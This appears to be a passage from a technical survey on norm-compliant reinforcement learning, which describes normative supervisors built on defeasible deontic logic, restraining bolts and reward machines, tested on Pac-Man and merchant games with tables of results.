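| r₁: ⇒ O(not lawn) | defeasible | keep off the lawn |
| r₂: builders ⇝ O(lawn) | defeater | if builders block the path, the robot may cross the lawn |
| r₃: fire ⇒ O(lawn) | defeasible | if there is a fire, get out of the way by moving onto the lawn |

The owner also gives r₃ priority over r₁. The logic derives an obligation to do p if two conditions hold:

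1. At least one strict or defeasible rule for p applies, which means that everything it requires is true.
2. Every rule for "not p" either does not apply or loses to an applicable rule for p that has priority over it.

On an ordinary day only r₁ applies, so the robot must stay off the lawn. When builders block the path, the defeater r₂ applies against r₁ and no rule outranks it, so the prohibition lapses. The robot still doesn't have to cross the lawn, because a defeater cannot create an obligation. In a fire, r₃ outranks r₁ and the robot must move onto the lawn. If the owner had forgotten to rank r₁ and r₃, the logic would derive neither obligation, whereas standard deontic logic derives a contradiction when two duties conflict.

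The theorem prover SPINdle computes the conclusions in time that grows linearly with the size of the theory. It logs each rule as applicable, discarded (because a condition fails) or defeated, so an engineer can trace why the supervisor blocked an action.

### From a game state to permitted moves

Suppose that Pac-Man stands at (2, 3), with open squares on all sides, and a scared ghost is two squares north of him at (2, 5). The norm base contains one norm, which forbids eating ghosts. The supervisor arrives at its advice as follows:

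1. A translator turns the game state into three facts: pacman(2, 3), ghost(2, 5) and scared(ghost).
2. The translator adds constitutive norms ("counts as" rules) for the current positions. If Pac-Man goes north he will be at (2, 4), and the ghost is one step from that square. A ghost at (2, 5) therefore counts as being in Pac-Man's northern range.
3. The vegan norm, ⇒ O(not eat ghost), applies in every state.
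4. Another "counts as" rule connects the norm to the controls. If the ghost is scared and in northern range, and eating it is forbidden, then going north is forbidden.
5. SPINdle derives O(not north). It derives no prohibition on the other four actions, because the ghost is at least two steps from the squares where they would leave Pac-Man.
6. The supervisor removes "north" and passes on south, east, west and stop, all of which are weakly permitted.

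If the ghost were not scared, the rule in the fourth step would not apply. The ban on eating ghosts would still hold, but no move would count as breaking it. (Pac-Man would have other reasons to stay away.)

The ghosts move at random, so going north would not necessarily result in eating one, but Neufeld and colleagues deliberately treat any action that could reasonably have that result as a violation. They generate the "counts as" rules again whenever the facts change, because this takes less time than giving the prover every possible rule at once. The theory rarely exceeded 50 rules, and SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to draw its conclusions and 97 milliseconds at most. This delay would matter more with a larger norm base or an agent that has to react faster.

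### When every move breaks a norm

The supervisor looks one step ahead, so it may let Pac-Man enter a passage in which he soon has no permitted action left. In one recorded case, a scared ghost was directly to his east and another was just around the corner to the northwest. He could go east, go west or stop. Going east would take him into the first ghost, going west might take him into the second, and if he stopped, the first ghost might walk into him.

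In such a state the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It takes each available action a in turn, adds O(a) to the theory as a fact, and runs the prover again. Rules that forbid a are now defeated, and rules that require it are applied. The supervisor ignores the prover's conclusions and counts the rules in its log:

score(a) = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

The supervisor then passes the highest-scoring action to the policy. If several actions tie, it passes them all and the policy chooses among them. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who held that when commands in the Vedas conflict, one should prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

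Adding a contrary-to-duty obligation shows the effect of the score. Under the new rule, if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, he must do so standing still. Neufeld and colleagues also had to add "counts as" rules in the opposite direction, from a move to the eating it would involve, and give them priority over the vegan norm. Otherwise the theory could not represent a Pac-Man who eats a ghost despite the ban. The simplified count below includes only the two norms, not the auxiliary rules.

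| Action | Do not eat ghosts | If you eat one, stand still | Score with the first norm only | Score with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| east | defeated | defeated | −1 | −2 |
| west | defeated | defeated | −1 | −2 |
| stop | defeated | applied | −1 | 0 |

With the first norm alone, the three actions tie and the policy may choose any of them. With both norms, "stop" ranks first, and it was the only action the supervisor recommended in this state after the researchers added the rule. The supervisor still reports a violation, so Pac-Man has done wrong even if he stands still, which matches the sub-ideal reading of such duties.

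One weakness of the score is that it weights every rule equally, so breaking a norm against killing carries the same one-point penalty as breaking a norm against littering. The result also depends on how the designer writes the norms, because splitting a prohibition into two rules that both apply to an action doubles its weight.

### A thousand games

Neufeld and colleagues trained two policies for 250 games each. The "hungry" policy learned to tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones and to hunt the scared ones. The training of the "safe" policy did not distinguish between the two kinds, so the policy learned to avoid all ghosts. Each row of the table covers 1,000 games.

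| Norm base | Policy | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | safe | 90.5% | 1208 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| none | hungry | 90.9% | 1608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| vegan | safe | 91.4% | 1217 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| vegan | hungry | 90.7% | 1210 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| vegetarian (spare the blue ghost) | hungry | 89.3% | 1344 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| cautious | hungry | 13.9% | 28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
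| over-cautious | hungry | 0% | −175 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Under the vegan norm, the number of ghosts that the hungry agent ate fell from about 1,740 in 1,000 games to 43, and it won as often as before. Its average score dropped by 398 points. At 200 points per ghost, the ghosts it no longer ate account for about 340 of these. The agent lost the remaining 58 or so because it was still following a policy trained to hunt ghosts, which presumably led to extra steps and missed pellets. In this case, filtering an already trained agent reduced its score by little more than the reward for the forbidden acts.

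However, the supervised hungry agent performed almost exactly like the unsupervised safe one, which ate 67 ghosts in 1,000 games and scored 1208. For this one norm, a designer could have achieved much the same by training an agent that cannot tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones. The supervisor's advantage is that the norm can change without retraining. In the vegetarian row, the same hungry policy under a different norm base ate no blue ghosts and 0.79 orange ones per game.

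The violation reports show that for nearly all of the 43 ghosts eaten, scared ghosts had blocked both of Pac-Man's ways out of a corridor or corner. The other kind of trap, a dead end with a ghost at its entrance, occurred only once in 2,000 games. Neufeld and colleagues argue that these are the only two situations in the vegan game in which Pac-Man has no compliant action. Their earlier paper had reported full compliance for the hungry vegan agent, but over only 100 games. At the later rate, the agent would eat about four ghosts in that many games on average, so the earlier result may be partly due to luck, though the training also differed.

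In a preliminary test of the vegetarian norm, Pac-Man ate a blue ghost without breaking any rule in the norm base. He and the ghost had moved onto a capsule at the same moment. The game made the ghost scared before determining who ate whom, but the supervisor's facts described the moment before the move, when the ghost was still dangerous, so a rule about scared ghosts could not apply. The researchers added a norm that kept Pac-Man away from capsules while a ghost was near, and he then ate no blue ghosts in 100 games. After the policy had trained for longer, he also ate none in 1,000 games without the extra norm.

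The supervisor can also store facts between steps, for example that Pac-Man has already eaten a ghost, so norms can depend on past events. One such norm, "all-or-nothing", lifts the ban after the first violation and turned out to encourage violations.

### Ranking the norms

One way to let some rules count more than others is to build the supervisor on a different kind of reasoning. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) used answer set programming, in which a programmer describes a problem in logical rules and a solver finds the sets of statements that satisfy them. Some rules can be weak constraints, which a solution may break for a penalty. Each weak constraint has a weight and a level. The solver first minimises the total weight of broken constraints at the highest level, and considers lower levels only to choose among the solutions that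 remain.

An obligation then becomes a weak constraint that penalises any solution that omits it. If a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner and her child needs to go to hospital, the duty to help the child gets level 3 and the promise level 2. A hard constraint rules out doing both, so the solver keeps the duty to help and drops the promise. When several small duties together should be able to outweigh a larger one, the programmer puts them all on the same level and uses weights instead.

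Hatschka and colleagues also show why a contrary-to-duty obligation differs from an exception. Suppose that a holiday cottage must have no fence, that any fence it does have must be white, and that cottages by the sea are exempt from the ban. Away from the sea, any fence violates the ban, and the owner must limit the violation by making the fence white. If the second rule were rewritten as an exception allowing white fences, the owner of a white fence would have done nothing wrong. By the sea, a fence is not a violation, so it can be any colour.

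They connected their version to the same trained Pac-Man agent. Under the vegan norm, Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with 43 under the original supervisor, and the average running time fell from 10.1 to 6.7 seconds. The difference in ghosts is small enough to be due to chance. Hatschka and colleagues also report an improvement under the vegetarian norm, from 0.01 blue ghosts per game to 0.001. But the 0.01 figure comes from a preliminary 100-game test of the original supervisor. In the original supervisor's 1,000-game test, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts.

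The ranking had a clearer effect. A "weak vegan" norm base placed the ban on eating the blue ghost at level 3. It placed two norms at level 2: a ban on eating the orange ghost, which lapsed once Pac-Man had eaten any ghost, and a duty to stop for one move after eating a ghost. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate about 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones. When he had to eat one of the two, he nearly always ate the orange one, which the norms ranked as the lesser evil.

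The method is laborious. Even a simple norm about ghosts required many weak constraints, because the programmer had to work out which moves could lead to eating one. Duties to maintain a state of affairs are harder still. Hatschka and colleagues give the example of a duty to keep a child dry, which might require keeping the child indoors because rain is coming.

### Why a filtered policy gets stuck

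The bottom rows of the results table show attempts to eliminate the last violations. Neufeld and colleagues added a norm that kept Pac-Man off the two capsule squares so that the ghosts would never become edible. With this "cautious" norm base, Pac-Man ate no ghosts in 1,000 games, but his share of games won fell from about 91 to 13.9 per cent, even though he does not need the capsules to win. The "over-cautious" norm base closed off regions of 3 by 4 squares around the capsules. These regions contain pellets he must collect, so he could not win, but the supervisor still enforced the norm.

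Part of the damage in the cautious version comes from new traps. A capsule that Pac-Man may not touch works like a wall and creates four more places where a ghost can corner him. Since the norms take precedence, he lets a dangerous ghost kill him rather than escape over the capsule. The rest comes from the policy, whose Q-values still include the blocked move. When the supervisor removes the best action, the second-best may be to stand still. Pac-Man is then in the same position at the next step, so the policy ranks the actions as before, and he stays there until the ghosts' movements change the ranking or a ghost eats him.

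A small change to the garden shows why waiting looks attractive to such a policy. Suppose that the robot can also wait at the gate, at the usual reward of −1 per step, and that the path is one square longer than before. The robot has learned its Q-values without a supervisor:

- lawn: 7.1, as before
- wait: −1 + 0.9 × 7.1 = 5.39
- path: −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 9 ≈ 3.85

The value of waiting is based on the assumption that the robot will take the lawn at the next step. If the supervisor removes "lawn", waiting has the highest value of the remaining actions, so the robot waits, finds itself in the same state, and waits again. If it waits forever, its actual return is −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10.

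If the robot had trained with the supervisor in place, it would have taken the path at the gate, because waiting would have been worth only −1 + 0.9 × 3.85 ≈ 2.47, compared with 3.85 for the path. Neufeld and colleagues see the cautious result as a reason to combine the supervisor with methods that learn the task and the norms together. The vegan norm's mild effect and the cautious norm's severe one also show that how much filtering harms a trained agent's performance depends on how the norm interferes with its learned behaviour. The vegan norm only blocks moves towards scared ghosts, for a limited time after each capsule, whereas the cautious norm permanently blocks squares that the trained policy would cross.

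### What temporal logic can take over

Shields look more than one step ahead, and an agent can train with them, so it would be convenient to translate a norm base into temporal logic and use the existing tools. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) examines how far this is possible. It distinguishes a formula that behaves like an obligation from one that only describes the behaviour of an agent that complies with an obligation.

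They prove that no formula of the first kind exists. Suppose there were a formula for "p is obligatory when q", true of exactly those traces that comply with the obligation. Take any trace that complies, so that the formula is true of it. The formula's negation should express that p is not obligatory when q, which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every trace complies with it. The negation must therefore be true of the same trace, which is a contradiction. The proof assumes only that the agent can comply with at least one obligation. It works because truth differs from compliance. An obligation and the permission to do otherwise cannot both be in force, but the same trace can comply with both.

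Formulas of the second kind exist for many norms. The formula for the obligation to do p when q is "always (if q then p)". An exception becomes part of the condition, so a ban on the lawn with a permission for days when builders are at work becomes a ban that applies on all other days. Working this out by hand would be tedious for a large norm base, so Neufeld and colleagues use the theorem prover. Their algorithm goes through every combination of labels, treats it as a set of facts, and uses the prover to determine which obligations hold. If one of them is unmet, the combination is a bad state, and the resulting formula requires the agent always to avoid bad states. A second pass handles obligations to take or avoid particular actions.

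The translation into temporal logic preserves priorities, permissions and "counts as" rules, because defeasible deontic logic has already resolved them. Each added label doubles the number of combinations, but the algorithm has to run only once, before training.

The test case was a game in which a merchant crosses a forest, collects wood and ore, and sells them at a market. In the first norm base, the merchant must not harm the environment. Deforestation counts as harming it, and picking up wood counts as deforestation, but a merchant without wood may pick up one piece. The translation handled these rules and the exception. The best route that satisfies the translated formula ends with one piece of wood, as does the route of an agent under the normative supervisor.

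The translation could not express prohibitions on actions exactly, because the labels describe states. To forbid cutting down a tree, the formula has to forbid the resulting change from a square with a tree to a square with wood. It therefore also forbids a merchant from walking from a tree to a neighbouring square where wood is already lying on the ground, since that step makes the same change.

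Contrary-to-duty obligations were a more serious problem. A second norm base requires the merchant to stay out of areas with bandits and, if he is in one, to negotiate, which means handing over his goods. There are two ways to define compliance with such a pair:

| Definition | What the merchant must do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| full compliance | break no norm at all | he cannot leave home, because every route starts through a dangerous area |
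| weak compliance | break the first norm only if he then keeps the second | he goes through both dangerous areas, although he could avoid one |

Neufeld and colleagues prove that each definition makes one of the norms redundant. Under full compliance, an agent that never breaks the first norm never triggers the second, so deleting the second gives an equivalent formula. Under weak compliance, the first norm can usually be deleted because only a breach of the second matters. Weak compliance suits the compensatory reading, on which paying the bandits makes up for breaking the first norm. It does not suit Forrester's puzzle, where it would permit people to murder as long as they do so gently. As the researchers wanted, the normative supervisor let the merchant into danger only where he had no choice, and made him hand over his goods there.

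This comparison is between specifications, not trained agents. The shielding software the researchers planned to use was still under development, so they identified by hand the best routes that each formula permitted. The result about contrary-to-duty obligations does not depend on those routes because it follows from the definitions. However, it applies only to a single formula that covers the whole norm base, and does not show what a designer can achieve with a separate formula for each norm.

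### Arguments among stakeholders

All these supervisors depend on a single agreed norm base, already written with its exceptions and priorities. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, lets stakeholders disagree about when a norm applies. Each stakeholder has an "avatar", a set of rules that turns facts about the current state into arguments and specifies which arguments attack which others. The system combines the avatars' arguments and attacks into a separate graph for each norm.

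To decide whether the norm holds in the current state, the system keeps only the arguments that the facts support and computes their grounded extension. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects those that the accepted arguments attack, and repeats this with the remaining arguments until nothing changes.

Alcaraz gives the example of a self-driving taxi that has stopped on a city road next to an almost empty car park. One norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that the vehicle is a taxi, which attacks the norm because taxis have to let passengers in and out. The law enforcement avatar attacks this argument by replying that there is a parking space nearby. Nothing attacks the argument about the parking space, so the system accepts it and rejects the exception for taxis. That exception was the only attack on the norm, so the norm holds and the taxi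 has violated it. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can break the tie. If the tie remains, the system treats the norm as defeated.

The graph therefore serves the same function as defeaters and priorities in defeasible deontic logic. Its advantage is that the police can contribute a relevant objection without knowing all of the taxi company's rules. The stakeholders still have to specify which arguments attack which, and if a stakeholder overlooks an objection, the exception still applies. The exceptions also allow norm avoidance, in which the agent brings about the circumstances that excuse it.

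The earlier supervisors filter actions, but Alcaraz uses this system, called the judge, to evaluate the agent during training. The judge checks the state that the agent has reached and returns −1 for every norm the agent has violated. The agent keeps these signals separate from its reward and learns two Q-values for each action, one for expected violations and one for expected reward. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward among those with the fewest expected violations.

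In another example, the taxi has to pick up a customer who is standing at the roadside, with a parking space nearby and a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour. Alcaraz assigns these values to its four options:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

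The taxi drives to the parking space at 50 kilometres per hour. Stopping on the road would earn the most reward, but the first step has already eliminated that option. Alcaraz also proposes a more lenient version, in which the agent may consider any action whose expected violations are within a set margin of the minimum.

This design avoids the stuck-policy problem because the agent learns its route and the norms together. It also looks more than one step ahead, since an action's expected violations include those it will lead to later. After training, the agent no longer needs the judge. The developers can remove the avatars, which may contain confidential information about the stakeholders, and reconnect them later to investigate an accident.

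In exchange, the design gives up two strengths of the earlier supervisors. First, it does not block forbidden actions. The agent has to commit violations during training to learn what they are, and after deployment it can still take a forbidden action if its estimates are wrong. Second, adding a norm requires retraining the agent. Without retraining, an operator can only switch existing norms on or off, and only if the agent's input during training included the status of those norms.

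Alcaraz tested the design on a 10-by-10 grid, where a taxi had to deliver passengers without driving on the pavement, speeding or stopping on the road. Over 2 million training steps, which took about ten minutes, the agents soon learned to avoid violations while earning close to the highest reward possible without violations. The test used three norms and two stakeholders, all written by the designer. It shows that an agent can learn from the judge's verdicts, but not whether real stakeholders could supply usable arguments.

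## Reward machines and restraining bolts that penalise violations

A large enough penalty keeps the garden robot off the lawn without removing any of its available actions. Norms with deadlines are harder to penalise, because whether a step breaks one depends on what the agent did earlier, while the reward in a Markov decision process depends only on the current step.

### Rewards that depend on the past

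Reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, remove this restriction. A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads the labels of each state the agent reaches, then moves to its own next state and outputs the reward for that step. (In the general version, a transition outputs a reward function, but a single number is enough for the norms here.) The wheel-wiping automaton becomes a reward machine if the designer attaches a penalty p to the move from "muddy" to "violated" and keeps the robot's ordinary rewards everywhere else.

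As in the earlier porch example, the robot needs the machine's state as part of its input. It learns separate Q-values for each pair of environment state and machine state, such as (porch, clean) and (porch, muddy). In 2022, Toro Icarte and colleagues also described a way to speed up this learning. Because the machine is known in advance, the robot can take one real step, calculate the reward it would have produced in each machine state, and update all the corresponding Q-values together.

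A later penalty has to be larger. In the garden without the porch, driving over the lawn and straight into the hall returns −1 + 0.9 × (9 − p), or 7.1 − 0.9p, while any route over the doormat returns 5.39. The penalty for muddy wheels must therefore exceed 1.9 points, compared with 1.71 for a penalty incurred one step earlier, on entering the lawn. If the penalty came after twenty steps, it would have to be about 14 points to outweigh the same advantage.

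### Restraining bolts

De Giacomo and colleagues proposed the restraining bolt in 2019 and named it after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. It consists of a labelling function and a set of temporal-logic formulas φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each paired with a reward r₁, r₂ and so on. A computer translates every formula into an automaton, and the agent learns over combinations of the environment's state with the states of all the automata. At each step it receives

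R′ = R + the sum of rᵢ for every automaton i that is in a final state after the step

where R is the reward for its own task. The bolt thus adds to a reward function that already exists, and the agent needs no model of its environment. The price is a larger problem, since three automata with three states each can multiply the number of states by 27.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that the obvious way to use a bolt for norms, rewarding compliance, backfires when the norms are conditional. A norm of the form "always (if β then α)" is true as long as β has never occurred, so the agent earns the reward at every step in which the norm does not apply. In their experiments, agents prolonged their runs to collect more reward and got stuck in cycles.

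They work through a small version of the merchant game. The merchant starts in an area with bandits, beyond which lie a rock, a tree and the market. He earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each one he sells. A norm forbids taking wood from trees, and the bolt pays r points for every step at which he is in compliance. With a discount factor γ, three policies are worth considering:

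| Policy | Value of the task | Compliance reward |
|---|---|---|
| take only ore and go to market | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ | r for ten steps |
| take ore and wood and go to market | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ | r for ten steps, minus the one at the tree |
| stay with the bandits, trying in vain to escape, until the run ends | −50γ¹⁵ | r for fifteen steps |

The designer wants the first policy to score highest. It beats the second only if r is greater than 50 + 100γ⁶, which is 103.1 when γ is 0.9. It beats the third only if r is less than 60.0, because a larger reward makes five extra steps among the bandits worth more than the whole trip to market. No value of r satisfies both conditions. Another discount factor might help, but the designer may already have tuned γ to the merchant's own task.

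A normative restraining bolt reverses this scheme by pairing each norm's violation specification with a negative reward, so an agent that triggers no norm receives no reward or penalty from it. In the example, the first policy is worth 75.4 points and the third −10.3, whatever the penalty. Only the comparison with the wood-taking policy still depends on the penalty, and any penalty above 103.1 is large enough to decide it.

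### An automaton for a hungry Pac-Man

The norm "eat a ghost before the score reaches 100" is an achievement obligation, which comes into force at the start of the game, when the score is 0. Its violation specification is "eventually (score 0 and (no ghost eaten until score 100))". The corresponding automaton looks like this:

| State | reads score 0 | reads ghost eaten | reads score 100 | reads none of these |
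|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle (start) | hungry | idle | idle | idle |
| hungry | hungry | idle | violated: penalty | hungry |
| violated (final) | returns to idle without reading anything | | | |

If Pac-Man eats a ghost in time, the automaton returns to "idle" and his obligation ends. If he reaches 100 points first, he receives the penalty. Eating a ghost is worth 200 points, so it takes the score past 100 in the same step. Read literally, the formula treats this as a violation, because no ghost had been eaten *before* the deadline. The score label therefore has to use the score before the move or exclude points for ghosts.

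The last row of the table is an addition to the standard construction. In an ordinary automaton for an "eventually" formula, the final state is a trap, because the formula stays satisfied once the event has occurred. The agent would therefore keep receiving penalties after it stopped misbehaving, and a second violation would add no further penalty. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. For punctual and achievement obligations, it returns to its initial state. For a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the obligation is still in force. For instance, a robot that must keep its lamp lit until dawn is penalised again for each further step that the lamp is unlit before dawn.

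As with any achievement obligation, Pac-Man can also avoid a violation by never reaching the deadline, but here that means staying below 100 points and giving up most of the score.

### Exceptions and secondary duties

A strong permission is implemented as a reward that offsets a penalty. In one of Neufeld and colleagues' tests, the merchant loses 100 points for extracting wood, but a second formula gives him 100 points if he extracts it while carrying none. He learned to extract wood exactly once. The formulas can refer to actions as well as to labels of states, so the restraining bolt can express a ban on cutting down trees exactly, which was not possible with the earlier translation into temporal logic.

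The bolt also handles contrary-to-duty obligations, because each norm has its own formula and penalty. A single formula for the whole norm base cannot express these obligations. The merchant loses 5 points for being in a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over his goods when bandits attack. After 5,000 training runs in a version of the game that forced him through the first dangerous area, he gave up his goods there and went around the second. Without the reset, he would have entered the second area too, because after the first violation his punishment would have been the same whether or not he entered it.

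The sizes of the two penalties do not reflect the importance of the norms. Staying out of danger is the primary duty but carries the smaller penalty, presumably because the merchant loses less reward by taking a detour than by giving up his cargo. A penalty has to exceed what the violation is worth to the agent. In the 2024 paper, the researchers found suitable values by trial and error.

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan later gave each norm its own Q-function and derived the penalties from a ranking of the norms. Because the Q-functions are separate, an operator can also suspend a norm after training by setting its weight to zero.

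### A supervisor's verdicts as penalties

Automata keep track of deadlines, but a designer has to write a formula for every norm. When a norm base contains many definitions and exceptions, a normative supervisor can determine whether actions comply. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* introduced norm-guided learning, in which the supervisor runs during training and gives the agent a reward of −1 whenever the theorem prover derives that the chosen action is forbidden. The agent learns one Q-function for these penalties and another for its task, and chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two or by putting compliance strictly first.

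The paper proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies comply best, because doubling every penalty doubles every total. However, a designer whose agent uses a weighted sum still has to find a large enough weight for the penalties.

The first test used a tiny Pac-Man game, a grid of 5 by 3 squares with one ghost. Agents trained for 9,000 games and played another 1,000, with or without the supervisor filtering their actions:

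| Agent | Supervisor filters actions | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained on reward only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| norm-guided | no | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| trained on reward only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| norm-guided | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

Norm-guided training preserved the agent's score, which filtering alone had sharply reduced. But the trained agent still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. The supervisor later prevented all but one of these violations by steering the same agent to permitted moves, so most of them were avoidable. The combination had the best score of the four and almost perfect compliance.

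In a larger maze with two ghosts, a norm-guided agent ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games, a filtered agent ate 43, and an agent with both kinds of control ate 21. The version that put compliance strictly first stayed in its starting position, where it could not break the norm.

The larger maze also revealed a weakness of learning norms. When the norm base permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts, the norm-guided agent still avoided them, because its input included the number of ghosts nearby but not their colours. After the researcher split that input by colour, the agent ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones in 1,000 games. A filtered agent with the original input did not have this problem, because the supervisor uses its own labels.

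Norm-guided learning in this form also fails with contrary-to-duty obligations. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) trained the merchant this way and found that he fought the bandits when he should have handed over his goods. Every action he could take in a dangerous area was a violation and incurred the same penalty, so he fought because that let him keep his cargo.

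Neufeld's remedy is violation counting. The supervisor now also counts how many obligations each action leaves unmet, and the agent chooses in three stages:

1. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations in the long run.
2. Among these, it keeps the actions that break the fewest norms now.
3. Among these, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Fighting breaks two norms and handing over the goods breaks one, so the merchant now gives up his cargo. The first stage makes him look ahead. On a map where avoiding the second dangerous area led to two others that he could not avoid, he chose to enter the second area and committed fewer violations overall. He minimises violations, which Nozick distinguished from obeying a side constraint. The long-run estimate still treats a step that breaks three norms like a step that breaks one, because the count of broken norms matters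 only between actions that tie at the first stage.

Running a theorem prover at every training step is slow, so Neufeld had the prover go through every combination of relevant labels and actions once, in about half a second, and stored the results in a table. This cut training time by over 99 per cent. The logic behind the supervisor still cannot represent obligations with deadlines, which restraining bolts handle easily.

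### Six norm bases and two algorithms

The most thorough test of penalties for norms is the 2026 study by Neufeld and colleagues, which combines normative restraining bolts with deep reinforcement learning. The agent plays Pac-Man in a maze of 5 by 18 squares with two ghosts. The study compares two standard algorithms, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). DQN uses a neural network to estimate Q-values. PPO trains a network that outputs the probability of each action, and limits how far these probabilities can shift in one update. The networks receive 83 features of the game, such as the positions of the ghosts, along with the current state of every automaton.

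| Norm base | What it requires |
|---|---|
| vegan | eat no ghosts |
| vegetarian | eat no ghosts except blue ones |
| hungry | eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 |
| hungry vegan | both "hungry" and "vegan", with priority for "hungry" |
| hungry vegetarian | both "hungry" and "vegetarian" |
| hungry penalty vegan | as "hungry vegan", and stop for one turn after eating a ghost |

Deriving the penalties from a ranking would have taken too much computation in this maze, so the researchers searched for them. For each norm base they tried 100 sets of penalties between 50 and 5,000 points, using whichever algorithm had done better in preliminary trials. They trained five agents with each set and kept the set with the highest weighted sum of score and compliance. For the vegan norm this was a penalty of 1,637 points, about eight times what a ghost is worth. As a check, they applied the same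 search to the merchant game. The penalties differed from those derived from a ranking, but the merchant learned the same behaviour.

With the penalties fixed, they trained 20 new agents for each combination of norm base and algorithm and had each agent play 10,000 games. Agents without a bolt won 84 per cent of games with DQN and 85 per cent with PPO, scoring 1,490 and 1,498 on average. The next table gives the results for the norm bases that have neither conflicting obligations nor a secondary duty, except "hungry vegetarian".

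| Norm base | Algorithm | Violations per game, no bolt | Violations per game, with bolt | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vegan | DQN | 3.71 | 0.009 | 93.1% | 869 |
| vegan | PPO | 3.64 | 0.005 | 89.2% | 839 |
| vegetarian | DQN | 1.85 | 0.053 | 89.9% | 1,214 |
| vegetarian | PPO | 1.82 | 0.024 | 87.7% | 963 |
| hungry | DQN | 0.65 | 0.121 | 82.4% | 1,438 |
| hungry | PPO | 0.73 | 0.056 | 83.2% | 1,441 |

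Under the vegan norm, a PPO agent ate about one ghost in 200 games, compared with more than three and a half per game without the norm. Its score fell by 660 points, less than the 728 points the missing ghosts were worth, because it won more often. When the normative supervisor instead imposed the vegan norm on an agent already trained to hunt ghosts, the agent lost about 58 points more than its missing ghosts were worth. The mazes and algorithms differ, but the results fit the expectation that an agent plays better when it learns its route and its norms together.

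In the vegetarian results, the violation count does not reflect the points agents lost by avoiding ghosts they were allowed to eat. DQN agents ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game, which the permission allows, but PPO agents ate only 0.73. The PPO agents learned to avoid ghosts in general, probably because the features made it hard to tell the two colours apart. They scored 251 points less than the DQN agents, nearly all of it because they ate fewer blue ghosts.

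### Conflicting norms

A hungry vegan cannot keep both norms once he passes 100 points. Since "hungry" has priority, the ideal behaviour is to eat exactly one ghost early in the game, which violates "vegan" once per game and never violates "hungry". A hungry vegetarian can satisfy both norms by eating a blue ghost early.

| Norm base | Algorithm | "Hungry" violations per game | Violations of the ban on eating ghosts | Games won |
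|---|---|---|---|---|
| hungry vegan | DQN | 0.406 | 0.093 | 18% |
| hungry vegan | PPO | 0.036 | 1.032 | 81.7% |
| hungry vegetarian | DQN | 0.173 | 0.206 | 89.4% |
| hungry vegetarian | PPO | 0.048 | 0.400 | 86.4% |
| hungry penalty vegan | DQN | 0.119 | 0.860 | 77.4% |
| hungry penalty vegan | PPO | 0.033 | 1.099 | 90.0% |

PPO came close to the ideal for a hungry vegan, although it ate more than one ghost in 5.6 per cent of games. DQN won only 18 per cent of games. It broke the hungry norm in about 41 per cent and ate a ghost in at most 9 per cent. In the remaining half, Pac-Man broke neither norm, which is possible only if he never reached 100 points. Holding the score down would be sensible if both penalties exceeded the points still to be won, but these averages cannot show whether the agents had learned to do this or simply played badly. The researchers had tuned the penalties for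 PPO in this norm base, which put DQN at a disadvantage, though DQN had also done much worse in the preliminary trials.

DQN never violated the secondary duty to stop for a turn after eating a ghost, and PPO violated it about three times in 1,000 games. DQN also did far better with this norm base than with "hungry vegan", which lacks only that duty. The penalties came from a separate search, so the improvement may have little to do with the added duty.

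Results for the hungry vegetarian are similarly sensitive to the choice of penalties. With an alternative set, DQN broke the hungry norm in 7.8 per cent of games, down from 17.3, and committed 0.05 vegetarian violations per game, down from 0.21, while its score fell by only 41 points. The norms were the same in both cases, so how well an agent complies depends partly on penalty values that have no meaning in the norms and that a designer can find only by training agents and counting violations.

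### Learning from images

Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on greyscale images of the game, reduced to a third of their original height and width. The networks received two consecutive frames, to capture movement, and the automaton states as a separate input. The automata still received their labels from the game itself, so the agents did not have to recognise violations in the images.

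Under the vegan norm, agents ate about one ghost in 1,100 games, fewer than with the hand-made features. The vegetarian norm was harder, with 0.10 violations per game, about twice as many as with the features. Neufeld and colleagues blame the ghosts' colours, which turn very pale orange and blue when the ghosts are scared. Under the hungry norm, violations rose slightly to 0.14 per game and the win rate dropped to 65 per cent, although the best trial did much better, with 0.07 violations per game and a win rate of 86 per cent.

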